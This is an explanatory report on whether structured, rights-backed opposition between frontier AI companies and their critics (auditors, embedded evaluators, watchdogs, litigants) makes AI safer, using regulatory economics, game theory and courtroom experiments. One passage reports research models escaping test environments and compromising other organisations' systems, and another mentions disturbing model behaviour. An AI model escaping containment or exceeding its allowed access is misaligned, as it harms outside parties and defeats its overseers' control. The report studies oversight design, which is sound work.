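# Can structured opposition between AI companies and their critics make AI safer?

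## What structured opposition between AI companies and their critics means

AI companies mostly decide for themselves how to test their models for danger and what to do about the results. Outsiders and some of the companies' own employees check that work, criticise it and sometimes sue over it. Structured opposition is one way to organise such checks. It puts parties with opposed interests in an ongoing relationship, under rules that give the critic rights the company cannot withdraw at will. A criminal trial works this way, since the prosecution cannot dismiss the defence lawyer. The main alternative is cooperative self-regulation, in which a company or an industry sets and checks its own safety rules and outsiders take part by invitation.

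AI policy now includes both approaches. In September 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their offices with employee-like privileges. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) attributes this promise to public and political pressure. The companies can let the promise lapse, whereas an Illinois law enacted two months earlier, SB 315, requires large developers to undergo an outside audit every year from 2028.

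### The parties

The companies in this report are frontier developers, also called labs, which build the most capable general AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best available, so the group of frontier developers changes as models improve.

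An evaluator is an outside body that tests a model or reviews a company's safety evidence. METR, a nonprofit, does both, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. An auditor checks a company's claims against a stated standard, as an accountant checks the books against accounting rules. AI auditing is new, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, is trying to set standards for it.

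Watchdogs use public information to criticise companies. AI Lab Watch, for instance, has scored labs on their safety practices. Unions represent employees, and some Google DeepMind staff have sought to form one. Litigants sue companies, as a family might after a death it blames on a chatbot. Regulators hold public powers. The European Commission, for example, enforces the EU's AI Act against companies that supply general-purpose models.

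### Four arrangements

Under pure self-regulation, a lab writes its own safety framework (a published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold) and then judges its own compliance. This creates a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow a review or sign off early so that a launch stays on schedule.

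In assessment by agreement, an outsider assesses the company only with its consent and on terms it negotiates. Most outside scrutiny of non-public information about AI models currently works this way. "There's no one forcing them to work with third-party experts," Miles Brundage told Fortune (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the step but pointed out that it fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. Nobody outside OpenAI had standing to demand the access Altman had pledged.

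The idea of structured opposition is older than the AI industry. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) proposed a version called tripartism, in which a public interest group joins the regulator and the firm as a third party. The group gets all the information the regulator has, can take part in their negotiations, and has the same standing as the regulator to sue or prosecute. Their simplest example is an elected union safety representative, whom the employer cannot send away. She goes round the workplace with the government inspector, asks questions at the closing meeting and receives a copy of the report. If the inspector declines to shut down a machine she thinks is dangerous, she can pursue the matter herself.

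Unregulated conflict covers protests, boycotts and press campaigns, in which critics have interests opposed to the companies' and no special rights. Researchers who test a model without the developer's approval are in a similar position. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that they risk losing access or facing legal threats.

Critics differ both in how far their interests oppose the company's and in how far rules protect their position. A protester strongly opposes the company but has little protection. The Illinois audit law protects the auditor's role by guaranteeing that an audit will happen and requiring auditors to be competent and financially independent of frontier companies. An auditor who meets these conditions may still be neutral or share the developers' general outlook. If injuries fall after a neutral inspector gains legal powers, that is evidence for the value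 of protected rights, but it doesn't show whether opposition is valuable.

### Five rights

How much protection a critic has in practice depends on five rights, and the typical answers differ by arrangement.

| | Self-regulation | Assessment by agreement | Structured opposition | Unregulated conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the critic | The company | The company, a charity or the evaluator itself | A source the company cannot cut off, such as union dues or a levy | Supporters |
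| Who chooses the critic | The company | The company | Members, a public body or a court | Critics appoint themselves |
| What the critic may see | Whatever management allows | Whatever the contract allows | Whatever the rules entitle the critic to | Public information and leaks |
| What the critic may publish | Whatever management allows | Findings, usually after company review | Findings, within limits the company did not set alone | Anything, at the critic's own legal risk |
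| What follows from a bad finding | The company decides | The company decides, perhaps under public pressure | A regulator, court or arbitrator can compel a response | Bad publicity, perhaps lost sales |

AVERI refuses cash from frontier companies and their executives but accepts credits for using their models, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). For audits on a larger scale, Brundage has suggested a pooled industry fund and a rule that "auditees can pay but not select". Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* develops the idea of a pooled fund and would have the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, convene the first contributors. Pooling alone would not settle who chooses the evaluators, and an evaluator that wants a lab to invite it back has a reason to soften its criticism even if the money comes from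 elsewhere.

*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, makes the most explicit demands on access and publication. It calls for evaluators to see what a lab's own highly privileged employees see. It would also narrow the redaction right, which is the company's power to remove non-public information from an outsider's report before publication. The right would have a time limit and cover only critical interests in matters such as intellectual property, privacy and security. OpenAI describes a looser practice, in which assessors publish more detailed work after a "confidentiality and accuracy review". Reviewing for accuracy could let the company influence the findings as well as protect its secrets.

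An outside evaluator with good access to a model may still not publish its results. In August 2026 AVERI reported a test of Google's model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in which Google could not see the questions and AVERI could not see the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that the company guards most closely. According to MINT Research, AVERI then gave Google the results in confidence, and no safety score was made public.

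The evaluator Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that evaluations inside the labs "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on development decisions. A law can also set the threshold for action so high that it is seldom met. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill from Anthropic under which government would act only on a finding of imminent catastrophic risk, on the scale of 50 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage. Critics can also face consequences for reporting bad findings, so the signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum letter ask for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unfavorable report.

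### Why it is hard to tell what makes companies safer

A safety outcome is a change in actual harm, such as deaths, injuries, emissions or incidents. An intermediate outcome is a change that may reduce harm, such as a corrected report, a fixed fault or a new policy. Evidence about AI tends to concern intermediate outcomes. For example, Brundage and colleagues cite government testers in Britain and the United States who found safety problems that developers fixed before release. This evidence is useful, but it doesn't show how much harm the fixes prevented.

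American hospitals show why a better score on a safety measure may not mean safer care. Medicare, the public insurer for older people, cuts payments to hospitals with high rates of hospital-acquired conditions, such as infections. Between 2014 and 2017, the rate of the targeted conditions fell from 99 to 86 per 1,000 discharges. But *Hospital-Acquired Condition Rate of Admitting Facility Does Not Predict Mortality* reviews studies including one that found no decline in deaths within 30 days and another that found the targeted measures improved no more than untargeted ones. An infection is a harm in itself, so the fall may be real progress, but the payment cuts also give hospitals a financial reason to lower the measured rate whether or not care improves.

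Comparing firms that have critics with firms that don't is prone to selection bias. Dangerous industries attract critics, and strict oversight of other technologies often began only after a major disaster, so a naive comparison would make critics look like the cause of accidents. Voluntary schemes have the opposite problem. Careful firms may sign up first because they have less to fear from inspection, which makes a scheme look effective even if it changes nobody's behaviour. Brundage and colleagues raise a related worry about AI audits, that responsible developers will bear the cost while the least responsible ones stay out. The best way to avoid selection bias is something close to an experiment, such as inspecting randomly chosen firms.

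Better checking also turns up more faults. *Beyond the operating room*, a review of infections after bowel surgery, cites a positive correlation between hospitals' infection rates and the quality of their audits. *Beyond the Reported Numbers*, on hospitals in southeast Romania, attributes differences in reported infections more to diagnostic capacity and reporting culture than to true rates. A hospital that reports more infections may therefore just be checking more thoroughly. This bias can be small, though. *Surveillance Bias in Child Maltreatment* describes two tests of whether families in support programmes attract extra reports of abuse because professionals are watching them. In the larger test, which compared about 9,500 families in a home-visiting programme with as many matched families, the extra reports made up at most 6% of official reports.

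Nobody can run that kind of test on AI incidents yet, because the companies hold the records. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credited the labs for reporting this but added that outsiders had no way to discover or verify what had happened. A lab with nothing to disclose may have had no incidents, or may not have looked for them. The Institute for Law and AI says one reason to make incident reporting mandatory is that companies may be reluctant to disclose serious events.

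### The case for opposition and the case for cooperation

Some argue that critics who depend on a company's goodwill soften their findings. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, imagines an evaluator who gets a job offer from the lab during an evaluation and worries that he would lose both the job and the next invitation if his report were harsh. Bak-Coleman argues that the AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard, AEF-1, would miss this problem because its employment check covers only people who work for the company at the time. Kalkar and colleagues report a subtler concern that evaluators and lab employees often share social networks and ideas about which risks matter, so an honest evaluator may overlook the same things as the lab. The forum post *Fighting scope and frame control from the frontier labs* concludes that leniency is out of place and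 critics should be much more adversarial. These are arguments from incentives, and they do not establish that any particular report was softer than it should have been.

In the extreme case, which the regulatory literature calls capture, a checker comes to serve the interests of the party it checks. Ayres and Braithwaite thought that capture and cooperation grow under the same conditions. Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky studied 96 Australian agencies and found cooperative enforcement more likely where an agency regulated few companies in a single industry, sent the same inspectors back each time and hired many of them from that industry. Repeated contact lets both trust and favours develop. Frontier AI looks similar, with a handful of companies and a small pool of experts.

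The other camp holds that hostility makes companies hide information. Anthropic faced a backlash in May 2025 after it candidly described disturbing behaviour by its model Claude Opus 4, and Fortune (2025) suggested that other labs might disclose less to avoid a similar reaction. Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research describes a smaller case, in which AI Lab Watch rated Google poorly on security because Google had disclosed little about it, and some Google DeepMind staff then thought the ratings less credible. Marking companies down for disclosing little gives them a reason to disclose more, but it also produces wrong scores for any company that is safe but shares little information.

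Companies also say that some of what a critic needs to see could help criminals or competitors, so they prefer to show it to people they trust. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) therefore presents outside assessment as a complement to internal work, "where appropriate". Regulators have met the same resistance in other industries. Ayres and Braithwaite warned that mostly punitive enforcement creates an organised culture of resistance, in which firms look for loopholes and the state writes ever more specific rules to close them. They also warned that profit-seeking firms will exploit a regulator who relies only on persuasion.

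Much of the disagreement is about whether legal rights can replace goodwill. If a legal right to documents gets a critic everything a friendly relationship would have, she can be blunt without losing access. But if companies respond to such rights by writing less down and handing over only what the law names, a hostile critic with strong rights may learn less than a friendly one with none. Critics with legal rights can also still be corrupted. Ayres and Braithwaite accepted that companies could capture public interest groups as well as regulators, and proposed having rival groups compete for the right to take part.

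## Theory: when opposed interests bring out the truth, and when they block it

Economists' formal models support both sides of this disagreement. Some describe a judge who must learn the facts from people with a stake in the answer, and these generally support opposition. Others describe a regulator and a firm that deal with each other year after year, and these support cooperation, but only when it is backed by a threat. Economists designed these models with courts, ministries and factories in mind, so whether the results apply to AI companies depends mostly on whether the assumptions hold there.

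### When both sides already know the facts

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when a judge can learn the truth from people who only want to win. A judge here is anyone who must make a decision based on other people's evidence, such as a regulator or a company's board. In their model, the parties can withhold evidence but cannot fake it.

Suppose a company and a critic both know that a new AI model rates 6 on a ten-point scale of danger. The company wants the judge to believe a lower number, and the critic wants her to believe a higher one. The judge is unsophisticated, meaning she believes what she sees and never wonders what either side is withholding. If the company's chosen results lead her to estimate 3, the critic gains by showing her results that raise the estimate. The company likewise gains by showing her reassuring results if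 the critic's lead her to 8. She ends at 6 because at any other number, one side has both a reason to correct her and the evidence to do it.

A sophisticated judge could manage without the critic. She would expect a company with good results to show them, so she would treat silence as a bad sign. A company with middling results would then have to show them too, or she would assume they were worse. The same reasoning applies to each worse result, so only a company with the most dangerous results would stay silent. Opposition therefore helps most where the audience lacks the time or expertise to reason this way, and least where a regulator already knows which tests a company must have run and asks for the missing ones.

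The result depends on conditions that are hard to meet. The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica give the central one in *Competition in Persuasion*: whatever the truth is, some party must want it known. Opposed interests usually meet this condition, but not always. A company seeking investors and a critic warning of catastrophe may both gain when people overestimate what a model can do, and then neither has a reason to correct the error. The party that wants the truth known must also have the proof. The critic in the example knows everything the company knows, but a watchdog working from public information does not.

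### When someone has to go and look

Much of the evidence about a new AI model doesn't exist until somebody runs tests, which cost money. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) asked how to pay for the search for evidence, and found that two partisans can be easier to motivate than one neutral investigator. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) restated and extended this argument in *Sequential Advocacy*.

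In a simplified version, a company plans by default to release a model to a few selected customers. Strong evidence of safety would justify a full release, and strong evidence of danger would justify cancelling. If neither turns up, or if both do and cancel out, the limited release goes ahead. A search for either kind of evidence costs 1 (say, $1 million) and succeeds with probability *q*. Nobody can hide or forge what a search finds. The judge cannot write a contract that pays for evidence directly, because a court could not verify its quality, so she has to tie pay to the decision.

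She first hires one neutral investigator, who earns *w* whenever the evidence overturns the default. He has looked for evidence of danger and is wondering whether to look for evidence of safety as well. If his first search failed, which happens with probability 1 − *q*, a second one earns him *w* with probability *q*. If the first search succeeded, a second can only hurt him, because with probability *q* it produces the evidence that cancels what he already has. On average, planning a second search adds

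*q*(1 − *q*)*w* − *q*²*w* = *q*(1 − 2*q*)*w*

to his pay. At *q* = 0.5 this is zero, so no wage will buy both searches. Paying him different amounts for the three possible decisions doesn't help either. He isn't lazy or biased. Finding both pieces of evidence looks, from the outside, just like finding nothing, and the judge can pay only for what shows in the decision.

Now suppose the judge hires two advocates. One earns *w* if she cancels, and the other earns *w* if she approves a full release. Each wins when his own search succeeds and his rival's fails, so searching earns him *q*(1 − *q*)*w* on average. At *q* = 0.5 this is *w*/4, so a wage of 4 covers the cost of his search. Each advocate wins one time in four, so the judge pays 2 on average, which equals the cost of two searches. The advantage shrinks when evidence is rarer. At *q* = 0.25, a neutral investigator needs a wage of 8 to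 do both searches, while each advocate needs about 5.3.

For safety critics, *w* can stand for any reward that depends on the outcome, such as damages for a litigant or new members for a union. Nobody pays them an actual wage for winning. The company hardly needs such a reward, because a launch already brings in revenue.

The example assumes that both advocates are equally good at finding evidence. Suppose instead that the critic has poor access and finds evidence of danger with probability 0.05, while the company still finds evidence of safety with probability 0.5. She now wins with probability 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, so she needs a reward of 40 to make the search worthwhile, while the company needs only about 2.1. Her average income is the same as before, but she gets paid only one time in forty. The theory assumes that she doesn't mind the wait, but a small nonprofit would. The larger reward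 gives her a reason to search but doesn't make her better at finding faults, so she still finds nothing nineteen times in twenty.

The judge also learns less when an outside critic finds nothing. Suppose half of all new models have a serious fault, and that a critic with full access finds every one while an outsider finds one in ten. Their chances of finding a fault in a new model are then 0.5 and 0.05, as before. If the critic with full access reports nothing, the judge can be sure there is no serious fault. If the outsider reports nothing, the chance of a fault falls only from 50% to 47%. A company that claimed its model had no serious fault because the outsider reported none would be wrong almost half the time.

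For a critic in this position, access helps more than money. If access raises her chance from 0.05 to 0.5, the reward she needs falls from 40 to 4, and her silence becomes more informative. But a little access may not help much. The 1997 version of *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, by the economist Hyun Song Shin, finds increasing returns to an interested party's information, so each improvement is worth more than the one before.

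The reward the critic needs also depends on timing. If both advocates search at once and the company finds its evidence early, the critic can at most return the decision to the default, and she stops looking unless someone rewards her for that. Beniers and colleagues show that smaller rewards are enough if the two sides take turns. The company makes its case first, and the critic then earns a reward for moving the decision one step from wherever the company left it. In the example, she now needs a reward of only 2 with good access, or 20 with poor access, half of what she needed before. This resembles a rule that a company must publish its safety evidence some weeks before a launch and give critics time to reply. Taking turns slows the decision or, if the deadline stays fixed, means that each side searches less.

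### When a party can hide or bend the evidence

Dewatripont and Tirole assume that nobody can hide evidence. Beniers and colleagues add that advocates would have nothing to hide anyway, because they look only for evidence they want to show. This is implausible for AI testing, because a company cannot design an honest safety test that produces only favorable results. When it looks for evidence of safety, it will sometimes find evidence of danger.

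The neutral investigator behaves differently once he can hide evidence. At *q* = 0.5 he becomes willing to plan both searches for a wage of 4, because he can hide a second piece of evidence that would cancel the first. But in the quarter of cases where he finds both, he shows the judge only one and collects his pay, and she overturns a default that she should have left alone.

Two advocates protect the judge better if each can find what the other is hiding. If the company hides a bad result, the critic has to rediscover it, and a critic who succeeds one time in twenty offers little protection. The judge then has to treat the company's silence as a sign of bad results. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared an arbitrator who hears two opposed parties with one who investigates the matter herself. He found hearing the parties strictly better, even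 when the investigating arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are. The advantage comes from placing the burden of proof on the better-informed party, because an arbitrator learns a good deal more when that party offers no proof than when her own investigation finds nothing. For AI, this favours a rule that a company may not release a model until it has shown evidence of safety, since a company that hides its bad results then has no case to present.

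A company that bears the burden of proof can still run many tests and show only the best results. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, treat this kind of selection as the basic weakness of adversarial procedure. In their model, the adversarial judge sees only the most favourable evidence from each side, while an idealised neutral investigator takes the average of a sample. The investigator is unbiased but knows less than the parties, and neither system is better in every case.

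Giving both sides equal time doesn't solve the problem. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) gives an example in which one advocate shows only findings with a value of 9 and the other only findings with a value of 4. If the audience sees equal numbers of each, the average is 6.5, but if four-fifths of all the findings were 4s, the true average would be 5. A hearing that gives a company and its critic an hour each can mislead in the same way, favouring the side whose evidence is less typical.

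Parties can also lie. *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) describes two equally informed rivals who can misreport the facts, at a penalty that grows with the size of the lie. One of its examples is industry-funded research that muddies the evidence on public health. In the game's stable outcomes, the judge learns only part of the truth, although both rivals know all of it. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) finds that a rival can make one source more careful while starting to misreport the facts itself. A watchdog that answers a company's spin with exaggeration would be an example.

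Hostility has mixed effects even in a single critic. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2009) consider an adviser who wants the same thing as the decision maker but starts from a different opinion. The further apart their opinions are, the harder the adviser searches for evidence, partly in the hope of persuading the decision maker, and the less she reveals of what she finds. On this account, a hostile critic will search harder than a friendly evaluator, but a judge should be more wary of what she leaves out, which is a reason to hear the company's answer before acting on her report.

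Unequal wealth can undo much of the benefit. In *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, Demougin and Deffains find that an adversarial trial always delivers a given standard of justice at a lower social cost than an inquisitorial one. They still think the inquisitorial trial may be the better choice, because the state controls spending on the investigation, while each side in an adversarial trial can search only as far as its own wealth allows. Frontier developers are far richer than the groups that criticise them. Funding critics through public money or a levy would narrow the gap, as would rights of access, which make each search cheaper. Experimenters have tested some of these ideas on real people, who are less calculating than the parties in the models.

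### Why a regulator and a company can both gain from cooperating

In all these models, the interaction ends when the judge decides. But a regulator and a company deal with each other repeatedly, and each can remember how the other behaved. *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz, 1984) models this repeated interaction, using pollution control as its example. The firm can comply in good faith or evade the rules where possible, and the regulator can apply the rules flexibly or strictly. Each cell in the table below gives the yearly cut in pollution, which the regulator wants to maximise, and the yearly cost to the firm.

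| | Flexible regulator | Rulebook regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

Scholz based two of the cells loosely on Californian cases. In one district, a firm and the local agency agreed on a change to the production process that cut emissions by more than the legally required scrubber would have, and cost much less. In another district, a firm fought a similar rule in court for years. It lost, installed the smallest scrubber the law allowed and ran it as inefficiently as it could. The tonnages and costs are Scholz's illustrations, and he made up the other two cells. In one, the firm takes advantage of a trusting regulator, and in the other, the regulator demands the scrubber even though the firm has already paid for its own improvements.

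If the firm and the regulator meet only once, they face a prisoner's dilemma, and cooperation fails. Whatever the other side does, the firm saves $1 million by evading, and the regulator gains 25 tons by insisting on the rulebook. When both do this, they end up with 75 tons and $3 million, although both would prefer 100 tons and $2 million.

The regulator and the firm can avoid this outcome if they deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose the regulator uses a strategy called tit for tat, in which it is flexible with any firm that complied last year and goes by the rulebook with any firm that evaded. A firm that cheats for one year saves $1 million, but the next year it faces the rulebook and pays $4 million instead of $2 million, even if it goes back to complying. Cheating therefore pays only if the firm values a dollar next year at less than 50 cents today. Scholz put the figure for a typical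 American corporation at about 80 cents, so most firms would do better to comply. The regulator also has to become flexible again once the firm complies for a year, because otherwise a firm that had cheated once would have no reason to stop.

The 80 cents figure holds only if the relationship continues. A firm that expects to go bankrupt, or expects the next government to abolish the regulator, cares less about next year. If it thinks there is less than a 62.5% chance that the rules will still apply, its 80 cents drops below 50 and cheating becomes more profitable. AI companies may reason this way if they believe the next model will decide who wins the market, or if they expect their regulator to lose its powers.

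Scholz also assumes that by the end of each year the regulator knows what the firm did. With his numbers, punishment costs a cheating firm an extra $2 million next year, which is worth $1.6 million today. If the regulator catches only some of the cheating, the expected punishment shrinks in proportion. Once the chance of getting caught falls below 62.5%, the expected punishment is less than the $1 million the firm saves by cheating. A regulator that learns about AI models mainly from the companies that make them may struggle to catch cheating that often.

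Cooperation saves the regulator money as well. In another of Scholz's examples, a regulator can spend $300 on a light inspection of a factory or $1,000 on a thorough one. The extra $700 yields an additional $800 of benefits to society at an evasive firm but only $600 at a compliant one, so a regulator that can tell the two apart should inspect only evasive firms thoroughly. Chester Bowles, who helped run American price controls during the Second World War, guessed that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would never obey, and the other 75% would obey if they believed the government would punish the 5%.

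Bardach and Kagan make the best-known argument against enforcing every rule in *Going by the Book* (1982), which draws on interviews with inspectors and the businesses they regulate. They argue that no rulebook can list every way a complicated workplace may hurt people, so an inspector who enforces every rule may still miss the most serious danger. He also "alienates the regulated enterprise and encourages noncooperative attitudes". Scholz adds that firms are more willing to report a newly discovered problem if they expect help with it instead of a new rule. Both points apply strongly to AI, where the rules are new and the people who first notice an unexpected danger usually work for the company.

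This argument supports cooperation with a regulator who can retaliate, but it offers little support for pure self-regulation. Under assessment by agreement, an outside evaluator who feels cheated has no rules to enforce, so the right-hand column of Scholz's table disappears, and the company's cheapest remaining choice is to evade and pay $1 million. Reputation or conscience may hold the company back, but his model doesn't include them. Rechtschaffen (2000), writing about environmental law, accepted some of the criticism of rigid enforcement but still wanted to keep deterrence as the foundation, and proposed adding help with compliance, more flexible penalties and mandatory disclosure. Later studies have tested how cooperative enforcement works in practice.

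Retaliation also does nothing about faults that a company doesn't know it has. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that firms often break rules through ignorance or bad management. A threat meant to deter deliberate cheating won't make those firms competent. AI companies don't fully understand their own models, so a critic may do more good by finding a fault than by threatening to punish one.

### A third party at the table

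Tit for tat works only if the regulator is willing to retaliate. Ayres and Braithwaite extended Scholz's game to show how a regulator can lose that willingness without taking a bribe. Each side gets 4 points for its best outcome in the table, then 3, 2 and 1 for the others in order. When a firm cheats a flexible regulator, the firm gets 4 and the regulator gets 1. If the regulator retaliates and the firm keeps evading, both get 2, so the regulator prefers to retaliate.

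Suppose that after years of friendly contact, the regulator gives some weight *a* to the firm's points and 1 − *a* to its own. Doing nothing about the cheating is now worth 4*a* + (1 − *a*), or 1 + 3*a*, while retaliation is still worth 2, so doing nothing becomes the better choice once *a* exceeds one third. A regulator that cares almost twice as much about the public as about the firm can therefore still let it cheat. Once the firm notices this, the threat of retaliation no longer keeps it cooperating.

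Some sympathy is useful, though, because it also makes the regulator less inclined to demand the scrubber from a firm that has already cleaned up. Ayres and Braithwaite call this efficient capture and want to keep it. The usual precautions against capture, such as rotating inspectors and limiting their discretion, remove useful and harmful sympathy alike. Their 1991 article *Tripartism* therefore proposes leaving the regulator its discretion and adding a public interest group to monitor how the regulator uses it.

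In this game, the group's right to sue replaces the retaliation that a captured regulator no longer carries out. Its right to see the regulator's information lets it identify which companies deserve retaliation. Its right to join negotiations lets it object before a deal is final, which is cheaper than going to court to undo the deal.

Adding groups also makes capture more expensive. In Scholz's table, unpunished cheating is worth $1 million a year to the firm, however many groups are watching. If winning over the regulator costs $400,000 a year, capture is profitable. If the firm must also win over two groups at $400,000 each, the total rises to $1.2 million and capture loses money. Missing even one group wastes the whole sum, since any of them can sue. Some activists can't be won over. Ayres and Braithwaite doubt that any company would be foolish enough to try to bribe Ralph Nader, the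 American consumer advocate. If all the groups sold out, their members would have a reason to vote out the leaders or start a new group.

*Activists versus Captured Regulators* (2013) considers activists who know less than the regulator, don't respond to money and impose costs through their actions. Society can still gain from them because they discipline a captured regulator. If the regulator isn't captured, the same activists may add only costs.

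Cooperation, however, lasts only if no group disrupts it. If one group sues a company that has complied, the company ends up in the $4 million cell. With the payoffs in Scholz's game, a company has an incentive to comply only if its chance of facing enforcement is more than 62.5 percentage points higher after cheating than after complying.

More enforcement can weaken the incentive to comply if it also falls on compliant companies. Suppose a regulator catches 80% of cheats and leaves compliant companies alone. This 80-point difference is enough to make companies comply. Now add a group that can sue but has no access to the companies' files. It can't tell cheats from compliant companies, so it sues 30% of both. Cheats now face enforcement 86% of the time and compliant companies 30% of the time. The difference has fallen to 56 points, which is no longer enough to make companies comply.

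If the same group can see the files, so that it sues only cheats and catches half of those the regulator misses, the difference rises to 90 points. An informed group can even substitute for a regulator so captured that it never acts. If the group sues 70% of cheats and no one else, complying is again the better choice.

So tripartism protects cooperation when the group has the same information as the regulator, but endangers it when the group has only a right to sue. Ayres and Braithwaite reach the same conclusion by looking at the group's incentives. A group that can't tell whether a company is complying does better to attack, because in Scholz's table the rulebook yields 25 more tons whether or not the company complies. Groups that rarely get a say also have reason to take whatever they can when the chance comes, because they can't count on another.

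Information may not be enough to restrain a zealous group. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that an environmental group that thrives on conflict may lose donations if it becomes conciliatory, and that union leaders can win votes with glorious defeats. They argue that groups settle for symbolic victories when they have no hope of real ones, and that power makes them more practical. Their examples are the national union federations of Australia and Sweden, which generally preferred negotiation to a quick win. But powerful unions may have been practical before they gained power, and the two examples can't rule that out.

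Ayres and Braithwaite also report weak evidence against tripartism. In a 1991 study of workplace safety enforcement in 34 American states, Scholz found that enforcement prevented fewer injuries where workers were more involved. But he measured involvement by how many complaints workers filed with the safety agency, which is very different from taking part in negotiations, and bad enforcement may itself have caused the complaints. Still, Ayres and Braithwaite admit that they have no evidence that activist groups will be as restrained as regulators usually are.

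Ayres and Braithwaite's theory also assumes that the public interest group shares the law's aim. An environmental group wants less pollution, which is also the purpose of a clean air statute, so the group should welcome some deals. Some critics of AI companies fit this assumption because they want safer releases, but others want frontier development to stop. For them, a well-run release is no better than a badly run one and may be worse, and they could use the negotiations to cause delay. Ayres and Braithwaite would let the state, or a council of public interest groups, choose who takes part, and with AI that choice could decide whether the arrangement works.

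## Laboratory experiments on adversarial and neutral fact-finding

Courts find facts in two main ways. In the adversarial procedure, which Britain and the United States use, each party gathers and presents its own evidence and the judge decides between them. In the inquisitorial procedure, common in continental Europe and Latin America, a judge or another neutral official runs the investigation. Since the 1970s, psychologists and economists have simulated both in the laboratory, where they control the facts and can measure how much of the truth reaches the judge.

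### What advocates look for and what they pass on

Defenders of the adversarial procedure often argue that partisans search harder for evidence. Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, tested this with 104 first-year law students, who played lawyers in an invented criminal case. A man had stabbed his friend with a piece of glass after the friend knocked him to the floor, and the only question was whether this was justified self-defence. The students bought facts with points that they thought would count towards their pay, and each fact cost more than the last. Half of them were advocates, who represented one of the two men and expected more money if he won. The other half were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision, and the verdict didn't affect their pay.

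The experimenters also varied how much of the evidence favoured each side. When only a quarter of the facts helped an advocate's client, advocates bought 26 facts on average, while neutral students bought about 20. When half or three-quarters of the facts helped the client, the groups did not reliably differ. A stake in the result therefore made people search harder only when most of the evidence was against them. The neutral students also did better than the advocacy models would predict, since they kept spending points on facts that earned them nothing.

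If AI companies behave like these advocates, a company will look hard for reassuring results when its early ones are alarming, but will have no special reason to keep looking when they are reassuring. Its critics will then have reason to keep looking, because they are the losing side.

The two groups differed much more in what they showed the judge. Neutral students passed on the mix of evidence they had found, while advocates left out almost everything that hurt their client. Lind and colleagues then combined the students' evidence in pairs to work out what a judge would have seen under each procedure. The table shows roughly how much of that evidence favoured one of the parties.

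| Share of the evidence found that favours the party | Shown by two neutral investigators | Shown by the party's advocate and a neutral investigator | Shown by two opposed advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 33% | 36% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| 75% | 75% | 88% | 64% |

When an advocate for one party worked beside a neutral investigator, the judge always saw evidence that was too favourable to that party. A company that argues its own case beside a neutral evaluator resembles that advocate. Replacing the neutral investigator with an opposing advocate removed the bias when the evidence was balanced. When most of the evidence was against one party, however, the judge still saw too much in its favour, because its advocate had searched harder and presented only the evidence that helped.

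Lind and colleagues saw some merit in this pull towards the middle. If the early evidence is one-sided by chance, the losing advocate's extra work makes up for it. But if the early evidence is accurate, the judge underestimates the stronger case, and a dangerous AI model would look safer than it is. Each figure in the table rests on between five and ten pairs of students, so the gap between 33% and 36% means little. Opposed advocates also gave the judge no more distinct facts than the other pairs did, with an average of roughly 18 to 20 in every arrangement.

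In an earlier experiment by the same team, published in 1972, decision-makers who began with a bias relied on it less when two opposed presenters gave them the facts than when one person did. This matters for AI if a regulator already trusts or distrusts a particular company.

In the experiments reported in Thibaut and Walker's book *Procedural Justice* (1975), people generally thought the adversarial procedure was the fairer of the two, even when they lost. Companies and critics might therefore be more willing to accept a decision reached this way, but a procedure can seem fair and still get the facts wrong.

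### When only one side knows the damaging fact

The law students could all buy facts from the same pool, whereas an AI company knows things its critics cannot look up. Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek (2000) studied this problem using a dispute between "Mr. Right", who ought to win, and "Mr. Wrong", who ought to lose and knew a fact that would discredit him. In the adversarial version, the parties controlled all the evidence and a referee only decided the outcome. In the inquisitorial version, the referee ran the inquiry and the parties were only witnesses.

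The inquisitorial procedure revealed more and produced more accurate decisions when only Mr. Wrong knew about the damaging fact. But when Mr. Right had a clue about what his opponent was hiding, the adversarial procedure did better on both measures. A partisan with a clue knows what to ask about and has a stronger motive than the referee to keep asking.

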